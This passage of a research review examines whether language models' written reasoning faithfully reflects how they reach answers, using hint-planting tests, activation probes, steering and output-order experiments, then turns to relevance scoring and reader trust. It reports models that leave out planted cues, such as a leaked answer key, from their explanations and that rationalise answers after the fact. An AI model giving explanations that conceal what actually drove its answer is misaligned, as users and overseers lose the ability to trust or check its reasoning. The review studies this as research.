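An answer-first reply can never meet this condition. A reasoning-first reply can meet it and still leave out the main cause.

### How to test an explanation

The best-known test plants a hint and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
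3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the explanation in those cases acknowledges the cue.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who also gave models solved examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention the cues.

A related test changes a fact in the question itself. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Matton and colleagues (2025) in which models chose between two candidates for a nursing job. The models consistently favoured the woman and cited her qualifications. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, the models still favoured the woman, and their explanations did not mention gender in either case.

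Other tests alter the model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. One cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. If the answer matches the one it gives after the full reasoning, the model didn't need the remaining steps. Another changes a number or inserts a mistake. Lanham and colleagues (2023) used both tests on Claude models and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

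The hint test works in either output order because it only needs an explanation to read. Cutting or editing the reasoning only works as a test when the reasoning comes before the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that the results of these tests are also easy to misread. If a model can answer an easy question without reasoning and a researcher inserts a mistake into its steps, a user would probably want it to ignore the mistake and answer correctly, but doing so counts as unfaithful reasoning. The answer may also stay the same after an edit because the model noticed the error and corrected it.

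### How often models mention a planted hint

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning in questions without planted hints.

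Order alone can't explain how often models describe a cue's influence, since the rate varies widely among models that all reason before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

Young ran the largest of these tests, with 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained almost none of this variation between models, but the kind of hint mattered a good deal. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

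| Hint pointing to a wrong option | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

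These percentages depend heavily on how the replies are judged. For the table, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other method counted any reply that matched a list of key phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of models. For the professor hint, that method gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% in the table. Evidently, most of the reasoning mentioned the professor, but much of it didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

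DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints varies widely between studies, so a single figure means little. The rate is 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, 59% in the one by Chua and Evans, and either 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the judging method. Young suggests that his figure is higher than the 39% because his hints were blunter, his definition of acknowledgement was looser, and the model may have been updated. He also ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint. In those cases, an explanation that left out the hint would be accurate.

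For a reader, the gap between the hidden reasoning and the visible reply is more worrying. In a simple keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the visible replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young thinks models suppress the information, but the prompt only told them to select an answer, so many of the replies may have contained no explanation. Asking for an explanation in both output orders would settle that.

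### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Several studies look for the answer inside the model before it appears in the text. Cox and colleagues did this with five small models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded each model's activations (its hidden states) at the last token before the reasoning began. For one set of questions, they averaged the activations that preceded a final "yes" and those that preceded a final "no", and took the difference:

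$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

For each new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in the direction of $\mathbf{w}$ and used that to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows averages over the five models.

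| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the answer was almost entirely predictable before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning hardly improved accuracy. On the logic task, the models seem to have worked out much of the answer as they wrote. The sports questions fit neither pattern, because their answers were fairly predictable in advance, yet reasoning improved accuracy almost as much as it did on the logic task.

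A predictable answer can still change when the reasoning does. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that led to the wrong conclusion, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, which are among the most predictable in the study. The models didn't need the reasoning for this task, but they still followed it when it was wrong. The paper's term for such answers, "pre-committed", is therefore too strong.

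Cox and colleagues also added a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations while the model was writing, to push it towards the opposite answer. This often worked, and it changed more answers than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one case, a push towards "plausible" led a model to assert that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and to base its answer on that. This shows that text before an answer can be a rationalisation. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary replies, because the push continued at every token and so directly affected both the reasoning and the final answer. Applying the push only before the reasoning starts would better test whether the model's state at that point determines the answer.

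Large reasoning models also settle on an answer early for some questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from unfinished reasoning: training a small network on the models' activations, forcing the models to answer early, and having another model read only the text. On MMLU exam questions, the first two methods predicted the answer much earlier than the text-only model did. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the network predicted the final answer with at least 90% confidence from beginning to end.

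One of those questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the network's confidence never changed. On a question about Python, the network at first predicted an answer that fits an older version of the language. Its prediction changed at about the point where the written reasoning mentioned the difference between versions.

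On GPQA's graduate science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and activations revealed the answer at about the same rate. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions, but it was weaker, so question difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

### Steps after the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning off after each sentence and recorded the model's answer and its confidence. Even though they excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, confidence usually jumped at one sentence, long before the reasoning ended. This jump often came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens for Google's Gemma 4, and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. The reasoning before the jump often mattered, because models sometimes gave one or more wrong answers with confidence and then abandoned them.

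The researchers then edited GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics, changing some of the numbers by 1 to 5, either in the sentences up to the jump or in those after it.

| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged, edits up to the jump | Answer unchanged, edits after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. This is a fair description of the unedited steps, since removing them doesn't change the answer. But the model doesn't always ignore these steps. When the researchers changed half the numbers in them, 28% of the answers changed too, although all the reasoning up to the jump was intact. The comparison between late and early edits is also somewhat uneven, because the model could still read a correct derivation in the runs with late edits.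 In the runs with early edits, the researchers removed everything after the jump, leaving no correct copy.

A model that settles on its answer early may still have reasoned its way to it. If it needs the first 40% of its steps to reach an answer and writes the other 60% anyway, the first part may be a faithful account and the rest mostly presentation, so a single verdict on the whole explanation would obscure the difference.

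### How a model can learn to skip its own steps

Reasoning can lose its influence during training even if it always comes before the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny transformers from scratch on chains of arithmetic such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

The answer is 96 because 18 − 19 = −1, and the sums use remainders after division by 97, so −1 becomes 96. The middle expression is the written reasoning. To test whether a model uses it, one can replace the 18 with 50. A model that follows the written step should then answer 50 − 19 = 31, while a model that works from the original question should still answer 96.

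The researchers introduced errors into some training examples by putting random numbers into the question or the reasoning. When the reasoning contained few errors, the models learned to follow it. Above a certain error rate, they increasingly ignored the reasoning and worked from the question. That threshold depended on how many errors the questions contained. If the reasoning in the training data is unreliable, a model can predict the answer better by not relying on it.

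When the reasoning contained no errors, either method would have fitted the data perfectly, yet the models followed the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since working from the written step takes one operation and working from the question takes two. When the researchers made the question harder to solve in one go, it took more errors in the reasoning before the models stopped using it.

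The behaviour also changed over a single training run. With errors in 1% of the questions and 10% of the reasoning steps, a model first followed the written step. Later it became uncertain whenever the step and the question disagreed, and in the end it mostly ignored the step. The text was in the same order throughout, so the order can't explain the change. But these are three-layer networks that do one kind of sum, and the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models. It shows one way unfaithful reasoning can arise, but doesn't measure how common it is in commercial systems.

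### The two orders compared directly

McMillan and colleagues compared explanations written before the answer with those written after it, using one measure of process faithfulness. They changed facts in each question, such as a patient's symptoms or a person's gender, and measured how much each change affected the answer. Another model judged which facts the explanation presented as important. The score is the correlation between a fact's effect on the answer and its importance in the explanation, so 1 means the explanation emphasizes exactly the facts that most affected the answer. Both prompts in the table below included three solved examples.

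| Model | Questions | Reasoning, then answer | Answer, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Social stereotypes | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | Social stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | Social stereotypes | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Medical exam | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | Medical exam | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | Medical exam | 0.14 | 0.42 |

The reasoning-first order scored higher in four comparisons, about the same in one and much lower in one. But each score comes from only 20 questions, and the 90% intervals are about 0.6 wide and overlap in every comparison. The results are compatible with a moderate advantage for either order.

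The measure has a weakness too. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects, so an explanation can score well by ranking the facts correctly even if none of them had much effect on the answer.

In another version, the model wrote an explanation without answering, then answered in a separate call that included the explanation. This version scored lower than ordinary reasoning-first prompting in five of the six comparisons, though again by less than the margins of error. It should have worked well if position were what made explanations faithful.

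### Why agreement between the orders is a poor test

Xie proposed order consistency as a sign of reliability. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) use it to measure faithfulness in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. They argue that if an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, moving the explanation should hardly change that answer. Their experiment is unusually clean because the two prompts differ only in the order of the answer and a short rationale in a JSON reply.

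In one task, two models that read both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, had to decide whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it, or did neither. For contradictions, Qwen-VL's F1 score was 79.2% with the rationale first and 52.1% with the answer first. LLaVA did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6%, compared with 62.4% with the rationale first. For sentences that the picture supported, the order changed Qwen-VL's score by less than half a point.

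Output order has large effects here, but agreement between the orders doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. On a task that asked which of two pictures matched a caption, LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time but was right only 0.8% of the time. The second picture was correct, and LLaVA nearly always chose the first. When the first picture was correct, its accuracy was about 95%. Liang and colleagues recognise this as a fixed bias. LLaVA's answers were stable because of the pictures' position, whatever reasons it gave about their content.

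The measure also fails in the opposite direction, by penalising reasoning that does real work. If a model's accuracy is $A_1$ in one order and $A_2$ in the other, its consistency $C$ can't exceed

$$C \le 1 - |A_1 - A_2|$$

because every question that it gets right in only one order is a disagreement. Qwen2.5-7B lost 67 points on school arithmetic when it answered first, so its consistency there can't be higher than 33%. Yet that loss is strong evidence that its answers depend on its written steps. Similarly, Qwen-VL's consistency on contradictions was only 58.1%, which may mean that its rationales were influencing its answers for the better.

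Fine-tuning raised that figure to 93.5%, but this isn't evidence of more faithful explanations either, because the training taught agreement directly. For this task, Liang and colleagues had Qwen-VL write the training rationales after showing it the correct label. They then trained the models to produce the same rationale and answer in both orders.

### An explanation for a different choice

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* adds a control that most order tests lack. The researchers compared choices given after an explanation, before an explanation, and with no explanation. Each model answered four questions about support for affordable housing in 90 matched sets of prompts.

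| Model | Same choice as when asked directly, explanation after | Same choice as when asked directly, explanation before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

The researchers sampled each reply separately and didn't repeat the direct question, so some disagreement may be random. The middle column roughly shows how much, because an explanation given after the choice can't have changed it. For Gemma, disagreement was about 34 percentage points higher when the explanation came first, far more than random variation seems likely to produce. For Phi, it was only 9 points higher, and most of the disagreement appeared in either order.

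Whenever Gemma's choice changed, it became less supportive of the housing. Explanations that came first also mentioned distance more often, by 14 points for Gemma and more than 30 for the other two models. Writing about distance may have made a nearby project look worse, but the study didn't test this by controlling what the explanations mentioned.

With the explanation first, then, Gemma was often explaining a different choice from the one it made when asked directly.

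## Does the order change how relevant and usable the reply is?

There is no good evidence that answer-first replies are more relevant than reasoning-first ones, or that readers clearly prefer them. Very few studies have compared the two, and nearly all the reader studies concern reasoning and explanations, not quoted evidence. For readers who want the answer at the top, a program can let the model reason first and then show the conclusion first.

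### How people and programs score relevance

The simplest way to judge relevance is to ask people. In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) took questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT write two answers to each, one normal and one deliberately incomplete. Two people chose the more relevant answer in each pair, and they agreed about 90% of the time.

A model can also judge the answers, using a written definition as its rubric. When ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10, it favoured the same answer as the people in 52% of pairs. When it saw both answers and picked one, it matched them in only 40%, which is worse than chance. Random tie-breaking probably pulled the first figure towards 50%, and the judge was a 2023 model, so newer ones may do much better.

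Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead trained small models as judges, and report that these beat Ragas by 14.4 percentage points on answer relevance. But the "irrelevant" answers in the training data included some that contradicted the correct answer. A judge trained this way may mark a reply down for being wrong, so it is poorly suited to measuring relevance separately from accuracy.

The Ragas method works backwards from the reply. A model reads the reply and writes questions that it would answer, three by default according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy* documentation. Another model turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average cosine similarity between the original question's embedding $E_q$ and those of the $n$ generated questions:

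$$\text{relevance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{E_q \cdot E_{g_i}}{\lVert E_q\rVert\,\lVert E_{g_i}\rVert}$$

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) for the ferry passenger's question and (0.6, 0.8) for a generated question. Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The table continues the example with invented similarities.

| Reply | Questions generated from it, with similarity to the original | Score |
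|---|---|---|
| No. The last ferry on a public holiday leaves at 17:15. | Can I catch a ferry at 18:00 on a holiday? (0.96) Is there a ferry after 17:15 on a holiday? (0.92) When is the last holiday ferry? (0.88) | 0.92 |
| Public holidays follow the Sunday timetable. | Do ferries run on holidays? (0.84) Which timetable applies on holidays? (0.80) What is the holiday timetable? (0.76) | 0.80 |

The second reply scores lower because it leaves out whether the passenger can catch a ferry. A false reply, such as "Yes, the last holiday ferry leaves at 18:40", could score as high as the first because it would lead to much the same questions.

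Es and colleagues found that this method agreed with people in 78% of pairs. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) criticizes the method because some generated questions were wrong or merely paraphrases, and because a cosine similarity has no obvious meaning as an absolute score. It isn't clear, for example, how much worse 0.80 is than 0.92. Some versions also penalize evasive replies. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* sets the score to zero if the model flags every generation as noncommittal, so an honest "the timetable doesn't say" could score zero.

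### More relevant, or just quicker to find?

The Ragas formula doesn't include the answer's position in the reply, but position could still affect the score by changing the questions a model generates from the reply. For example, the model might generate a question about whether the passenger can catch a ferry if the reply opens with "No", but one about timetables if it opens with the Sunday timetable. Position could also affect ratings from a person or a model judge if the first sentence influences how they rate the whole reply.

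A model that answers first might also write a shorter explanation with fewer digressions, which would make the reply more relevant.

To separate these causes, one could take a finished reply, move only the sentence containing the answer, and score both versions. Any change in score would come from the scorer, because the content is identical. Comparing replies that the model wrote in each order would then show the combined effect. With human readers, one could also record how long they take to find the answer, since finding it sooner makes a reply more usable but not more relevant.

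No published experiment seems to have done this. Qian and colleagues' results for a conclusion-first template don't fill the gap, because they measure accuracy.

### What readers prefer

In a rare direct comparison, *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who wanted help with a headline. Participants saw GPT-3.5's suggestions with several kinds of explanation, including one before the headline and one after it. When people rated each reply separately, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how competent, useful or trustworthy they found it.

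When people ranked replies written without access to the author's earlier texts, trustworthiness differed widely between most kinds of reply, but not between those that explained before the answer and those that explained after it (p = 0.53). The paper's discussion nevertheless concludes that explanations after the answer ranked highest with or without those texts. The p-value doesn't support this for replies written without them, so at most people preferred answer-first replies when the model had the earlier texts. GPT-3.5 also wrote each reply separately, so the headlines could differ as well as the order. Some participants did list "answer followed by justification" among the things that made a reply more trustworthy.

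In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people answers to factual questions and varied when the reasoning appeared. People accepted 89% of the answers when the reasoning appeared at once, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when they had to press a button to see it. The differences weren't significant, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also never showed the reasoning before the answer. A few participants commented that they wanted a summary first and the full version on demand, which is weak evidence for putting the answer first.

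The order of sentences can affect what people take in. Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, showed 122 people explanations of recommendations, each made of six fixed sentences on matters such as price and access. When the order followed what a person had emphasised in earlier written answers, they got 86.5% of comprehension questions right, compared with 64% to 73% for three other orders, but they were no more likely to accept the recommendation. This suggests that the best order may differ from one reader to the next. It doesn't show that the answer should come first, because all six sentences were supporting information.

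Explanations also take time to read. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of recommendations on very small screens, people took longer to choose when they saw an explanation, though structured explanations delayed them less than unstructured ones. Putting the answer first lets readers skip the explanation, but readers who judge a reply by how quickly they can use it may choose a worse one. *Trust Me on This* (2026) reports that people often favoured a poorer reply because it was clearer or more practical.

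### Which forms of reasoning help people check a reply?

Lim and colleagues tested how well people could evaluate GPT-5's output in six forms. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. Each person saw three problems of one type: school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several sources, or logic and symbol puzzles. One problem tested whether they understood the structure of the reasoning, another whether they could find an error in it, and the third how far they would rely on it.

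The researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six forms, then inserted a single error into some of the replies.

| Form of the reply | Preferred overall | Inserted errors located | False alarms on correct replies | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
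| Majority choice of five attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| Solution from a reusable template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on every measure except preference. The most popular form, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Confidence was also a poor guide to performance. When people were asked which form gave them most confidence in a decision, 16 chose the plan, 15 chose the series of smaller questions, and only 4 chose step-by-step reasoning.

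These percentages are based on small counts. The plan leads in overall preference by only two people. Each participant saw each form only once in the error task, and the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with 2 mistakes out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in locating errors is more convincing, though the comparison is uneven because only two of the forms had errors inserted into factual questions.

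None of the six forms puts an answer before its reasoning, so the study can't show which order is easier to check. Other differences in layout don't always matter. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students understood reasoning about equally well whether it was presented as a debate, as separate attempts with a vote, or as a graph.

### Do explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers?

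Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person saw one of five kinds of reply and earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

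| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The argument written afterwards raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about four judgements and could be chance. The 7-point fall with arguments on both sides could also be chance. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that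 reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right.

This is also the closest thing to a test of whether the order affects persuasion, since one model wrote its reasoning before the answer and another wrote a one-sided argument after it. The results were within 4 points of each other, but the difference between the models could have hidden an effect of order.

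People's sense of being helped was misleading. They rated the argument written after the answer as helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though the argument had played no part in producing the answer.

Other studies disagree about how much harm explanations do. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction first and its explanation second. When the prediction was wrong, their own accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they read the explanation. Explanations helped more in *LLM4Trust* (2026), improving 20 volunteers' accuracy by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. Differences in how often the explanations were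 right probably account for some of the disagreement.

Readers are worst at noticing missing steps in an explanation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one moral judgement each, with reasoning that was either sound or deliberately flawed. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. A confident tone made them less likely to spot a flaw, and their trust mostly followed whether they agreed with the verdict.

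One way to limit persuasion is to withhold the model's answer. In *Graphionale* (2026), people answer the question themselves, read the model's reasoning without a recommendation, and then revise their answer. The researchers chose this design because earlier work had found that people think more analytically without a recommendation. It suits someone who must make their own judgement, but not someone who only wants a fact, such as a ferry's departure time.

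### Reasoning first, with the answer on top

The order in which the model writes need not be the order in which the reader reads. A program can do the following:

1. Have the model write its reasoning.
2. Have it write the answer.
3. Have it write a brief explanation for the reader, based on the reasoning and the answer.
4. Display the answer, then the explanation, and hide or fold away the reasoning.

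The model can write all three parts as separate fields in one reply, and the program can then rearrange them. Alternatively, the model can write the final text in a second call that includes the reasoning. Lim and colleagues used two calls for their step-by-step form. The second call contained the question and the reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer is".

An ordinary answer-first prompt doesn't do the same job in a model without hidden reasoning, because the model then answers before it has reasoned.

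Reasoning before answering adds text and makes the reader wait longer. Suppose a model reads a 2,000-token document, writes 600 tokens of reasoning, and then gives the reader a 150-token answer. If it writes 50 tokens a second and reading takes no time, the reasoning adds 12 seconds to the 3 seconds needed to write the answer.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
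| Answer first, in one call | 2,000 | 150 | Under 1 second |
| Reasoning, answer and explanation in separate fields | 2,000 | 750 | About 12 seconds |
| Reasoning in one call, final text in a second | 4,600 | 750 | Just over 12 seconds |

The second call reads both the document and the reasoning. Leaving out the document would save 2,000 tokens, but the model couldn't check the final text against it. A model that has already reasoned in private has done most of this processing, so it can usually put its answer at the top without another pass.

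Another risk is that the final text departs from the reasoning. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) changed the conclusion of a model's reasoning and let the model continue to its reply. They checked whether the answer matched the altered conclusion, and whether the answer changed when the model could write an explanation first. The six open models they tested often added new reasoning at this stage and frequently gave a different answer from the one in the reasoning they were given. The new answer may sometimes have been better, since the altered conclusion could contradict sound steps before it. But the reader would then see an answer that the stored reasoning doesn't support.

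A model can also fail in the opposite way, by copying a mistake. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, received correct working for 200 arithmetic problems but with a wrong answer in the last sentence. The model repeated the wrong answer 47% of the time and never gave the right one. Even with unaltered solutions, it gave the right answer only 33% of the time, so stronger models may behave differently. Still, a second pass that copies the last line won't catch an error there.

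Readers notice some of these mismatches. Several participants in the study by Sun and colleagues said they trusted a reply less when its reasoning supported a different answer from the one it gave, even if the given answer looked right.

Developers can measure the problem with the definition in *CORA* (2026), which counts a reply as inconsistent if its reasoning implies another answer or gives no real support for the one stated. They can also prevent the simplest mismatches by having the program copy the answer field to the top unchanged, so that the model rewrites only the explanation. This would keep 17:15 from becoming 17:50, but the explanation could still leave out the holiday rule, and a missing step is the flaw that Park and colleagues' readers were least likely to notice.

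## What can be mistaken for a format effect?

The scoring program, the token limit, the grading model or the choice of questions can give two templates different scores even if the order made no difference to the model's answers. These factors can also hide a real effect. Errors in extracting the answer from the reply are especially likely to distort comparisons of output orders, because they depend on where the answer appears. Nearly all the evidence here comes from changes to wording, punctuation or the position of reasoning, not the position of quotations.

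### Answers the program can't find

Some scoring programs take the first answer they recognise in a reply. This suits answer-first replies but goes wrong when a reasoning-first reply names an option before rejecting it, as probably happened to MedGemma on the medical exam. Other programs take the last answer, which suits reasoning-first replies but can go wrong when an explanation follows the answer.

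*SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges of other models' solutions, shows how the second error could happen. Its program tries six rules in turn to find the verdict in a judge's reply. The most reliable rule looks for a verdict in a box, and the last takes whichever of "correct" or "incorrect" appears last in the text. A reply such as "That is incorrect, because the correct time is 17:15" would probably reach the last rule, which would record the verdict as "correct".

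A program may also find no answer at all. Suppose it marks a share $A$ of replies correct, finds no answer in a share $u$, and counts those as wrong. If it reads the rest properly, the true accuracy lies in the range

$$A \le A_{\text{true}} \le A + u$$

Unreadable verdicts can leave a wide range of possible values for a model's true accuracy. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of twelve model judges with human preferences in seven languages. Qwen2.5-72B matched people on 46.2% of verdicts and GPT-4o-mini on 46.6%, but the scoring program could read only 87.6% of Qwen's verdicts, compared with 99.3% of GPT-4o-mini's. If both accuracy figures count unreadable verdicts as errors, as the paper's main score does, Qwen's true accuracy could be as high as 58.6%, while GPT-4o-mini's can't exceed 47.3%.

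Leaving out the unreadable verdicts would give Qwen about 53% and GPT-4o-mini 47%. This assumes the unreadable verdicts would have been right as often as the others, but hard questions may well produce messier replies.

A comparison of templates should report the share of unreadable replies for each template. A count of unreadable replies would have helped explain the below-chance scores that Qian and colleagues reported. Researchers should also rescore every reply with a second method, such as a model that reads the whole reply, and have a person check the cases where the two methods disagree. If the gap between the templates changes with the method, part of it comes from the scoring.

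### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artefact?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed details that shouldn't affect a prompt's meaning, such as spacing, capital letters and colons. For each of 53 classification tasks, they measured the spread, which is the difference between the best and worst accuracy $A_i$ over all the formats $i$:

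$$\text{spread} = \max_i A_i - \min_i A_i$$

With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the spread for LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points. In a wider search of 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56, and 17 points for LLaMA-2-70B.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks using 12 differently worded templates, and scored the replies both conventionally and with a model judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the reply. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The paper also reports a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of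 0.5 can't differ by more than about 2.4 points.

They also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 1 means that they always did.

| Benchmark | Average rank correlation, conventional scoring | Average rank correlation, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
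| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the conventional program simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and it did as well as the judge, so a careful program can be good enough. On NarrativeQA, it counts matching words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the expected answer is "50 years". Three students also marked 3,600 of the replies, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's.

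In the multiple-choice tests, however, the conventional method took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, without reading a reply, so those results don't show that programs misread replies. Some templates asked for a reply beginning with words such as "I have chosen option", so the probability of a letter at the start may have been a poor guide to what the model would have chosen.

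The average can also stay stable while individual answers change. By the students' marks, 73% of questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA, only 52% were. Wording evidently changed many answers, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked options by probability, one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the reply started with the right answer, the median spread grew to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. With that method, accuracy correlated closely with how often the model gave any valid option.

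One of their own examples shows how much scoring can matter. The task was to classify stereotypes in short passages, and the two formats differed in whether colons followed the words "passage" and "answer".

| Scoring method | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable option | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Start of the reply | 61.2% | 33.2% |

If both rows come from the same model, as they appear to, the scoring method decides which format wins.

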